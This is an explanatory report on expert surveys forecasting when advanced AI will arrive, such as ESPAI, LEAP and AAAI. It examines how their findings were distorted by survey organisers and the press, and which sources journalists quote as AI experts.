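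In little more than a year, between the 2022 survey and the one in October 2023, the averaged forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The year by which forecasters saw a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved less, from 2029 to 2027. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, thousands of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation.

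Question wording, the choice of respondents and the two ways of asking about dates do not explain the shift. Grace says that AI Impacts used almost identical questions every time. In 2023 AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. One of the two ways of asking about dates produces later dates, but even respondents asked that way in 2023 put the 50 percent point 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the 2022 forecast that combined both ways.

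Many researchers probably did change their minds, because a shift of 13 years in 16 months is too fast for turnover alone. Changes in who responded could still have contributed. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave earlier dates than those with one from North America in all three rounds, so a change in who publishes or replies could move the average even if no individual changed their mind. The field is also young and gains many new authors every year, and a newcomer who has always expected AI soon lowers the average as much as an established researcher who changes their mind.

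A 2019 follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether individual experts had changed their minds. *2022 ai expert survey results* reports that much of the 2019 data could not be directly compared because many questions had been reworded, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. A member of Zhang's team replied in a comment that people who had also taken part in 2016 received exactly the question they had answered then. Any change in that subgroup's answers would therefore be a change of mind.

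Forecasts for individual tasks shifted much less than forecasts for everything at once. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. This is partly because many of the dates were already close. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and a date that close cannot move 13 years earlier.

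Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Researchers had not necessarily become more sceptical about those tasks. Someone in 2016 could expect AI to do a task in 2020, but anyone who thought in 2023 that AI still could not do it had to choose a later year. Grace and colleagues also kept every old task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it.

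Respondents expected surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers to be automated later than the 2016 respondents had, and AI researchers to be automated earlier. So even in the years when "experts expect AI sooner" was a fair summary of the overall forecast, it was wrong for three of the four occupations.

Researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but their opinions about what would follow it hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of it, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. The only one of these medians to rise was the probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession 30 years afterward, which went from 50 to 60 percent.

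AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 estimate comes from an earlier round and is no longer the latest view of AI researchers. The organisation's website calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

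### Asking the same panel again

LEAP avoids the problem of turnover by surveying the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts, along with a group of superforecasters and a sample of the public, and sends them new questions on subjects such as robotics, security and the automation of AI research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was the first report to compare panellists' forecasts with their own earlier ones. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, each panellist divided 100 percent among the levels of a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, according to how likely they thought AI was to reach each level of impact by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of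 the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable with the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

| Mean expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who completed both waves, so the rise cannot be due to a change in the sample. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups, while the public fell further behind both. The most common first choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026, when 43 percent chose it.

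Individual forecasts moved less uniformly than these averages suggest. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level, and 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. "Experts raise their expectations of AI" is a correct report of the mean, but it doesn't describe the participants who lowered their forecasts.

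The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, and the result is easy to misquote. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. An AI system would qualify if it could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post gives a stricter definition, under which the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The median expert put the probability of such agreement at 80 percent and the median date, if it happens, at 2050. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80 percent, but gave a median date of 2047.

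The 50 percent forecast for 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 percent, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional forecast is 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so it passes 62.5 percent around 2057. This is rough, since it combines the medians of two questions and draws a straight line between two dates, but it shows that leaving out the condition can make a forecast about seven years too early.

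On nearer and more measurable questions, the superforecasters again expected slightly faster progress than the experts. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts expected models to reach 3.4 hours at the same success rate by the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This fits the finding in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that AI experts' forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow.

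### Which dates can be compared

| Survey | Who answered | Main event | Year of a 50 percent chance | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Müller, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 (2050 among the most cited) | Not asked |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 authors from two venues | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2136 |
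| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 authors from two venues | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 2116 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts on a fixed panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Not asked |

The main dates go from 2040 to 2061, back to 2047 and then to 2050. Only the ESPAI rounds can be compared directly, because they asked the same question. Bostrom and Müller's 2040 is a forecast of an easier event, made by a group with a special interest in it.

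ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 come from surveys that differ in their definitions, panels and questions. LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and may cost more than a person. Other things being equal, it should arrive earlier, yet its date is later. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, who may be slower to expect AGI than machine-learning researchers are. The question also requires most panellists to agree that AGI exists, and recognition could trail the event by years. The three-year difference is therefore not good evidence that experts have become more cautious. The institute presents only the question about impact by 2040 as a repeat, so LEAP does not yet show whether its panel's AGI forecast has changed.

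*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the earlier dates in ESPAI reflect real progress or an old habit among forecasters of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. The review wrongly calls 2061 and 2047 medians. Under a fixed habit, the number of years between each survey and its forecast date would stay the same, and the date would move one year later for every year that passed. In ESPAI the distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the forecast date did get closer. However, 24 years is within the range that the habit predicts, and LEAP's 2050 was also 24 years away when the panel answered. If later surveys keep placing AGI about 24 years away, that would support the habit explanation.

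### What researchers were saying in autumn 2026

In a survey that made news in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The result adds less to the record of forecasts than its coverage might suggest, because it concerns policy. A researcher might want to slow down because machines seem about to overtake people, or because today's systems already do damage that nobody is dealing with. The result therefore doesn't show which capabilities researchers expect, or when. It also combines people who would slow development with people who would stop it, and the two groups may want quite different laws.

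In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares two gatherings he attended. At Asilomar in California in 2017, he met people from the technology industry, futurists, and academics like himself who disliked speculation. The academics remembered the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much. At an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in October 2026, he found it harder to sort people into such groups. He writes that it is now "very hard to find concrete tasks" that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do in the near future. Some carry on living as before, he writes, even though they say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough.

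This is one person's impression, and people who attend AI safety events are more likely than most to expect powerful AI. He is probably right about the general direction, since ESPAI and LEAP found the same one using more careful methods. But his remark doesn't show that AI researchers agree that AI will soon do everything. A researcher can decline to name a task that is impossible for AI without predicting that AI will succeed at all of them. Suppose she thinks AI has a 90 percent chance of being able to do each of ten tasks by 2030, and that the ten are independent. She would not call any of them safe, but the chance that AI can do all ten by 2030 is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A panel could therefore be unwilling to bet on any single task staying beyond AI and still put AGI decades away.

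### How far apart experts still are

The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive by 2065, again assuming that it arrives this century. This 26-year range describes how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how much the experts disagreed. If every expert had given exactly those dates, the range would be just as wide, even though they all agreed.

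Experts also disagree widely. In the 2016 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked whether it was broadly correct to argue that AI systems doing research would set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop of ever faster progress. Twelve percent of respondents thought this quite likely, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. Random answers would have given each option about 20 percent. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was an even chance, which is compatible with the same split.

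LEAP found some convergence among experts on the size of AI's impact. The share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level for 2040 rose from 38 to 53 percent between the two waves.

Forecasters who specialise in the subject can be far from the panel's median. Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Shortly before, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

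They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself might account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. LEAP's experts had answered six months earlier, so they could not have taken this into account. One forecast also covers a single occupation while the other covers every desk job, but that difference can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. Someone who expects AI to replace the best AI researchers next year would have to think its progress then slows dramatically to accept 2050 for the rest of office work. A few colleagues who build their forecasts together are also not independent, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what the field believes.

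People who share a worry about AI may have different kinds of AI in mind. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with suggestions that ranged from repairing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different futures. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that could hack systems and prove theorems far more easily. Others pictured AI that runs factories and acts in the physical world by itself, or AI that understands the world in ways humans cannot comprehend.

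## How survey findings change on the way to a headline

The people who run a survey rewrite its findings in summaries, footnotes and blog posts before any journalist reads them, although journalists usually get the blame when the public receives a distorted version. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, published a LEAP forecast as a probability that it had never asked anyone to estimate. For the AAAI survey of 2025, however, the press supplied the words "dead end".

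### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

The AAAI survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025), which 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI also wanted the opinion of its whole community, so its staff sent out a questionnaire on the report's 17 topics and received 475 responses. Among respondents, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave corporate research. About 20 percent were students, and just over half were in North America.

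The 76 percent behind the Live Science headline rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. AAAI made the first small change to this finding when it commented that the result suggested doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms were sufficient for general intelligence. A researcher could doubt that scaling up current approaches will be enough and still expect new ideas within the current paradigms to lead to AGI.

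Nearly every news report gave the 76 percent as a share of 475 respondents, but that total is probably too high, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI (AI that perceives and acts in the physical world). AAAI warned that the people who chose embodied AI were self-selected. If as many people chose AGI as chose reasoning, the 76 percent would be about 200 people out of 260. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that topic.

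Live Science put "dead end" in quotation marks in its headline, but none of the people it quotes uses the phrase. The article opens by calling the respondents "industry experts", although fewer than one in five worked in corporate research. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, published on the news site Futurism, Landymore wrote that it was "safe to say" that researchers widely saw scaling as a dead end.

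AAAI's question about AGI does not support either headline. A researcher who thinks today's models will reach AGI once they have a better memory would say that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed, but also that current models are most of the way there. The question also didn't cover whether the spending was wise, and a company can earn back its investment without building AGI. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the AAAI panel, told Live Science that many start-ups in the field would probably fail but that some were likely to be "wildly successful".

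The harsher tone came largely from one organiser, Stuart Russell. He told Live Science that AI companies could not afford to admit a mistake, and Landymore quotes his remark to New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced". Russell's opinion was worth reporting, but the headline about billions of dollars fits it much better than it fits the respondents' answers. Landymore effectively attributed one man's view to a majority of AI researchers.

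Other outlets changed the finding in smaller ways. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed it to a "panel of hundreds" of researchers, merging the panel of 24 with the people who filled in the questionnaire. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* came closest to the original because it kept the word "alone". However, both TechSpot and Brodsky, in the IBM article *Beyond big models*, wrote that the survey revealed "growing" scepticism, which a single survey cannot show.

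Articles also differed on what respondents doubted. Live Science wrote that they doubted the scaling of large language models, and The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also named language models. This change is fairly harmless, because anyone who doubts that scaling up all current approaches will be enough must also doubt that scaling up one of them will be. But doubting a narrow claim does not imply doubting a broader one. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that AAAI's members had said neural networks alone would not be enough, a much broader claim because it covers networks that nobody has designed yet.

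Another survey question gives some support to the broader claim. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, the older kind of AI based on explicit rules and logic, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half and 38.2 percent said a quarter or less. So at least 61.8 percent thought neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level reasoning, although the question did not cover intelligence in general. The Decoder called this result a "strong consensus", but more than a third of respondents disagreed with the majority about how much symbolic AI is necessary.

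It is also easy to misread the finding that 79 percent of respondents said public perceptions of AI's capabilities do not match reality. Live Science presented it as a result of the disappointments with scaling. Most respondents probably thought that the public overestimated AI, since 90 percent thought the mismatch was hindering research and, of those, 74 percent said that hype was driving research directions. But a mismatch can also mean that the public underestimates AI. Henry Kautz, who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag "about a year or two" behind the technology.

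### What "current approaches" covered

The phrase "current AI approaches" doesn't specify any systems, so each respondent had to decide what it included. Reasoning models were hard to classify because they were already in use but still very new. AAAI cited the January 2025 paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, but mentioned "so-called 'large reasoning models'" only as research into making language models' reasoning more dependable. A respondent could reasonably have counted them as either a current approach or a future one.

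The term "scaling" is just as unclear. It can mean making a model larger, giving a reasoning model more computing power to practise on problems, or giving it more time to work on each answer. Some respondents may have been judging only the first of these, and others all three, which together covered nearly everything that AI companies were doing.

Journalists and policy writers also disagreed about this. Landymore treated letting a model spend longer on an answer as a cheaper alternative to scaling, and Live Science wrote that respondents saw combining reasoning models with other systems as an exciting path forward. But *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, presented the 76 percent as doubt about the approach that relies on predicting the next word in a sentence. Reasoning models also produce their answers word by word,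 so Brookings readers would assume that respondents had dismissed these models, while Live Science readers would assume the opposite. The responses to AAAI's question cannot show which interpretation is right.

In early 2025, about three quarters of those who answered, in a mostly academic sample, thought AI developers were unlikely to produce AGI by doing more of what they were then doing. Anyone who quotes the figure now should give its date, because the respondents had barely had time to try reasoning models and many of them may have changed their minds.

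AI has improved enormously since then, but this alone does not prove the respondents wrong. They gave no deadline, and an outcome they called unlikely could still happen. Developers have also changed their methods, as anyone who thought in 2025 that scaling needed new ideas would have expected. To refute the majority, AGI would have to come from systems that differed from those of early 2025 only in size, data and computing power.

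Progress should still have changed their estimates. Suppose a respondent gave scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI. She thought that very rapid gains over the next two years were 90 percent likely if scaling was going to succeed, and 45 percent likely if it was not. After seeing such gains, she should raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 0.33.

She has moved a long way, but would still answer "unlikely".

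In its coverage of the survey, Live Science described recent model releases as appearing to stagnate, and reported that some respondents pointed to plateauing test scores and to the failure of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 to appear. OpenAI has since released both GPT-5 and GPT-6. Someone arguing that sceptics were wrong in 2025 has a better case against these claims than against the 76 percent.

### A predicted vote published as a probability

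The researchers introduced the error in LEAP's best-known figure. On 10 November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In it, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the panellists had not been estimating that chance. Gizmodo's article on the "average expert" repeated the figure accurately.

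The institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and turn it into a film. The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for AI progress. It plans to settle the question by polling the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030. The average answer was 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

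The panellists were therefore forecasting the result of a vote. Murphy and colleagues printed the correct question in an appendix, but a footnote described it as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, and the main text reported the answers as the probability that each scenario would come true.

The predicted vote equals the chance of rapid progress only under special conditions. Let *q* be a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it was, and *b* the share that would choose it even if it was not. The panellist's average expectation of the vote is

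s = qa + (1 − q)b.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, works through examples of this kind. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and who expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it does not. Her expected vote is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Reporting that answer as her probability would overstate it by more than half.

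The same formula shows how little an answer of 23 percent reveals about what a panellist believes:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 23 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| 60 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent |

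The published sentence is guaranteed to be true only in the first row, where the whole panel later recognises what happened. The second row describes someone who is nearly certain that progress won't be rapid but expects a fifth of her colleagues to say later that it was.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, illustrated it with an election. A candidate forecast to win 55 percent of the vote could have a 70 or 90 percent chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Because they would all agree on whether it had, Bouchard thought the only sensible answers were about 0 or 100 percent, neither of which is the probability of an eruption.

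The volcano example is less damaging to the institute than it seems, because the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. titotal reports that the institute uses squared error, under which people do best by giving their average expectation, so someone who thought an eruption 51 percent likely should answer 51. The trouble with the AI scenarios is that people will probably disagree about which one came true, and the institute told panellists that reasonable people might dispute its descriptions.

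Few panellists probably worked this out. The scenario descriptions run to about three and a half pages, and titotal points out that they don't end with a reminder of the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted to misreading the question. If the researchers confused a vote with a probability in their own report, some of their panellists surely did too. The 23 percent is therefore probably an average of answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them now.

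### How the institute corrected its report

The correction took about three weeks. Bouchard (2025) published the first criticism, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, on 14 November, four days after the LEAP report came out. Bouchard mainly argued that the slow scenario was "nearly AGI or AGI outright" and therefore far too ambitious as the lowest option. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied on 17 November that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

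Murphy agreed in the same reply that the report should call each scenario the "best matching" of the three, because panellists had to choose one even if they expected a world slower than "slow" or faster than "rapid". But Murphy defended describing the results as probabilities, because the institute was relying on the group's later judgement to settle the question. On 20 November Bouchard explained the difference between a predicted vote and a probability, and titotal then took up the argument with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed its report and its online announcement. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

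The institute gave titotal good reasons for asking about votes. Forecasters may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so the institute needs a vote to score their accuracy. Ezra Karger, another of the researchers, also argued that asking about the group's judgement stops a stubborn panellist from just repeating a personal opinion. titotal accepted that the institute needs questions it can score, but replied that one answer mixes a panellist's view of AI with her view of the panel. That seems right, since someone who answers 50 percent may expect an even chance of rapid progress, or may think that her colleagues will vote more or less at random.

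Karger also replied that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on them. This is largely true. Murphy and colleagues found, for example, that the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The report compared the two groups on general capabilities (the scenario question), white-collar jobs and the Millennium Prize Problems. The last two comparisons still support the conclusion, but the scenario question produced the only figure that directly covered general capabilities, and that figure is now unreliable. It was also the one journalists were most likely to pick.

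Murphy and colleagues also loosely described the 28 percent probability of slow progress as a chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". The slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, which is some way beyond the technology of 2025. A reader who saw only the summary would conclude that the experts gave near-stagnation more than a one-in-four chance, when the scenario they had read described steady improvement.

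### The reasons missing from a forecast

The institute received a complaint about its report on LEAP's fifth wave, even though its numbers were correct. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how accurately AI systems predict events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post on 23 February 2026, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on the subject.

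Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the blog post with the full report and finds that the post left out a passage on what beating the test would mean. According to that passage, many forecasters thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, but struggled with geopolitical judgement. Others warned that the test's design favoured AI.

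ForecastBench compares people with machines using the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.04, while someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and every adjustment adds uncertainty to the comparison.

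AI systems also get many attempts. The institute tests several of them every two weeks, and one respondent remarked that, with enough evaluations, a system would eventually pass by chance. Suppose ten systems, all slightly worse than the superforecasters, each have a 1 percent chance of a lucky pass in each round. Over a year they make 260 attempts, and the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 93 percent. This overstates the chance, since systems that face the same questions tend to do well or badly together, but it shows how a superforecaster could expect an AI to pass by 2028 without expecting it to be the better forecaster.

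When the institute called superforecasters bullish, it therefore reported a forecast about a test as if it were an opinion about AI's ability. The press had no part in this change. It was a milder fault than the 23 percent, because the institute published the missing passage in its full report and said in the same blog post that the significance of the milestone "is debated", though without explaining the debate.

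Good Judgment also had a commercial interest in the answer, and was selective itself. It wrote that "many" respondents who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, without saying how many. It quoted one superforecaster who thought the test was harder than it looked, and that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. The company also wrote that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on questions from prediction markets, with error scores of 0.40 and 0.59 in early 2026. The AI's error was 48 percent larger than the superforecasters', but the same gap means that theirs was only 32 percent smaller than the AI's.

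## Whom journalists present as AI experts

Most news stories about AI quote a few people and cite no survey, so readers have little choice but to take those people's opinions for the opinion of the field. Journalism researchers have counted whom reporters quote, and although their counts differ a good deal, most show more sources from companies than from universities.

### Companies and scientists in the news

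*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), states that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, that 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk, and that a third relied on industry sources. The last figure contains a small error. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) reports that 33 percent of the sources, rather than the articles, came from industry, and 17 percent from universities. The two measures differ because an article can quote several people.

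Later studies have counted sources in other news coverage. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined three months of New York Times articles. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) found 1,247 attributed statements about language models in 905 articles from ten German newspapers. *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) examined 529 sources in two Spanish newspapers and found that about a quarter were women.

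| Study | News coverage | Sources from business | Sources from science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German newspapers, November 2022 to April 2024 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Barakat | New York Times, January to March 2024 | 67 percent | Not given separately |
| Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández | El País and El Mundo, January to June 2025 | 49 percent | 31 percent |

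The table can't show a trend because each row is a snapshot. The working paper *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) covers a much longer period, 75 years of coverage in five newspapers. Its preliminary results suggest that the types of expert reporters use have changed, along with the experts' nationality and gender.

Some of the differences between the rows come from definitions. The German tie between business and science depends on counting researchers in company laboratories as scientists. When Lüders and colleagues moved researchers who depend on outside interests to the business side, business had 34 percent and science 25.5 percent, although they warn that some of those people may not work for companies. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) involves a similar choice. It found people from companies in 65 percent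 of 399 articles from five US newspapers, and researchers in only 29 percent. But 24 percent of the articles cited other experts, such as scholars of ethics, and adding them to the researchers brings the two groups close to parity.

Lüders and colleagues also classified people by their expertise. Of the roughly 730 appearances in German coverage by people with real expertise on language models, 41 percent were by people who build AI systems, 20 percent by people who study how the technology works and what it can and cannot do, and 25 percent by people who assess its social, legal or ethical effects.

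### The same few names

Reporters also return to the same academics. Brennen and colleagues searched coverage from 1980 to 2019 in 114 major news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. The ten most mentioned people received 77 percent of all mentions in the UK sample and 70 percent in the US sample. More than half of the 300 never appeared, although their work accounted for over half of the sample's academic citations.

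Forty-nine of the 300 leading researchers in the sample had ties to a company. They made up 16 percent of the sample but received 65 percent of the mentions, or about nine times as many per person as the others. A statistical model that allowed for career length, gender and other factors put the ratio at 35 in the UK and 21 in the US, with a large margin of uncertainty. The Reuters Institute, which published the study, found no significant relation between a scholar's citations and their mentions. Reporters may still consider academic standing, since everyone in the sample was already a leading researcher.

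Company ties may not cause the media attention that experts receive. Technology companies do have large press offices, and one British journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire academics who are already famous.

British journalists told Brennen and colleagues that a new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable, so they stay with people who answer quickly and speak well. One tabloid reporter admitted to rewriting quotations from other outlets, and described it as "bridging the line with stealing". When several outlets do this, one interview can look like several independent confirmations.

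German coverage was less concentrated. Lüders and colleagues found that 83 percent of the people quoted appeared only once, but the other 17 percent accounted for 43 percent of all appearances. Two company heads appeared most often, Musk 33 times and Sam Altman of OpenAI 32 times.

### What a count of sources misses

Journalists supply most of the interpretations of AI in news coverage themselves, and counts of quoted people leave these out. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, coded who put forward each interpretation in 1,588 articles from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US, published in the two years before ChatGPT. Journalists put forward 63 percent, business people 13 percent and scientists 11.5 percent.

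Zai and colleagues also counted voices with software. Politicians made up 33 percent of voices in that count, compared with 3 percent in the human count, and journalists' share was lower, at 15 percent. The software counted named people who were the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were expressing a view, and it rarely recognised an article's author as a speaker. The human count is more believable, but a gap this large is a reason to check how any such study identified its speakers.

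None of these studies measures accuracy, which would require comparing each quoted claim with what AI systems could do on that date. Lüders and colleagues recorded what kind of expertise people had but did not analyse what those people said about AI's abilities. They classify Altman as an expert developer because he works for an AI company, and they illustrate this with his warning that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited". People in industry can play AI down, professors can exaggerate, and an engineer who has tested a system may describe it better than a professor who hasn't.

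### Developers' claims repeated unchecked

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the perceptron, one of the first machines that could learn. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes it as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for perceiving and sorting images. On 13 July 1958 the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" about it. Another Times headline called it the embryo of a computer designed to "Read and Grow Wiser", according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*.

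The newspaper's excitement came from Rosenblatt himself, who claimed that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were "conscious of their existence". He had trained a machine to recognise simple patterns, so Popular Science was justified in writing of "Machines that learn" in 1958. But the "brain" was only a forecast, and Rosenblatt, who worked at a university, stood to gain the most from it.

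In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) classified the people quoted in news articles by whether they had a stake in the particular AI product under discussion, rather than by their employer. University researchers who talked about their own systems therefore counted as having a stake. The sample was 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 46 percent of those that also quoted others and 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

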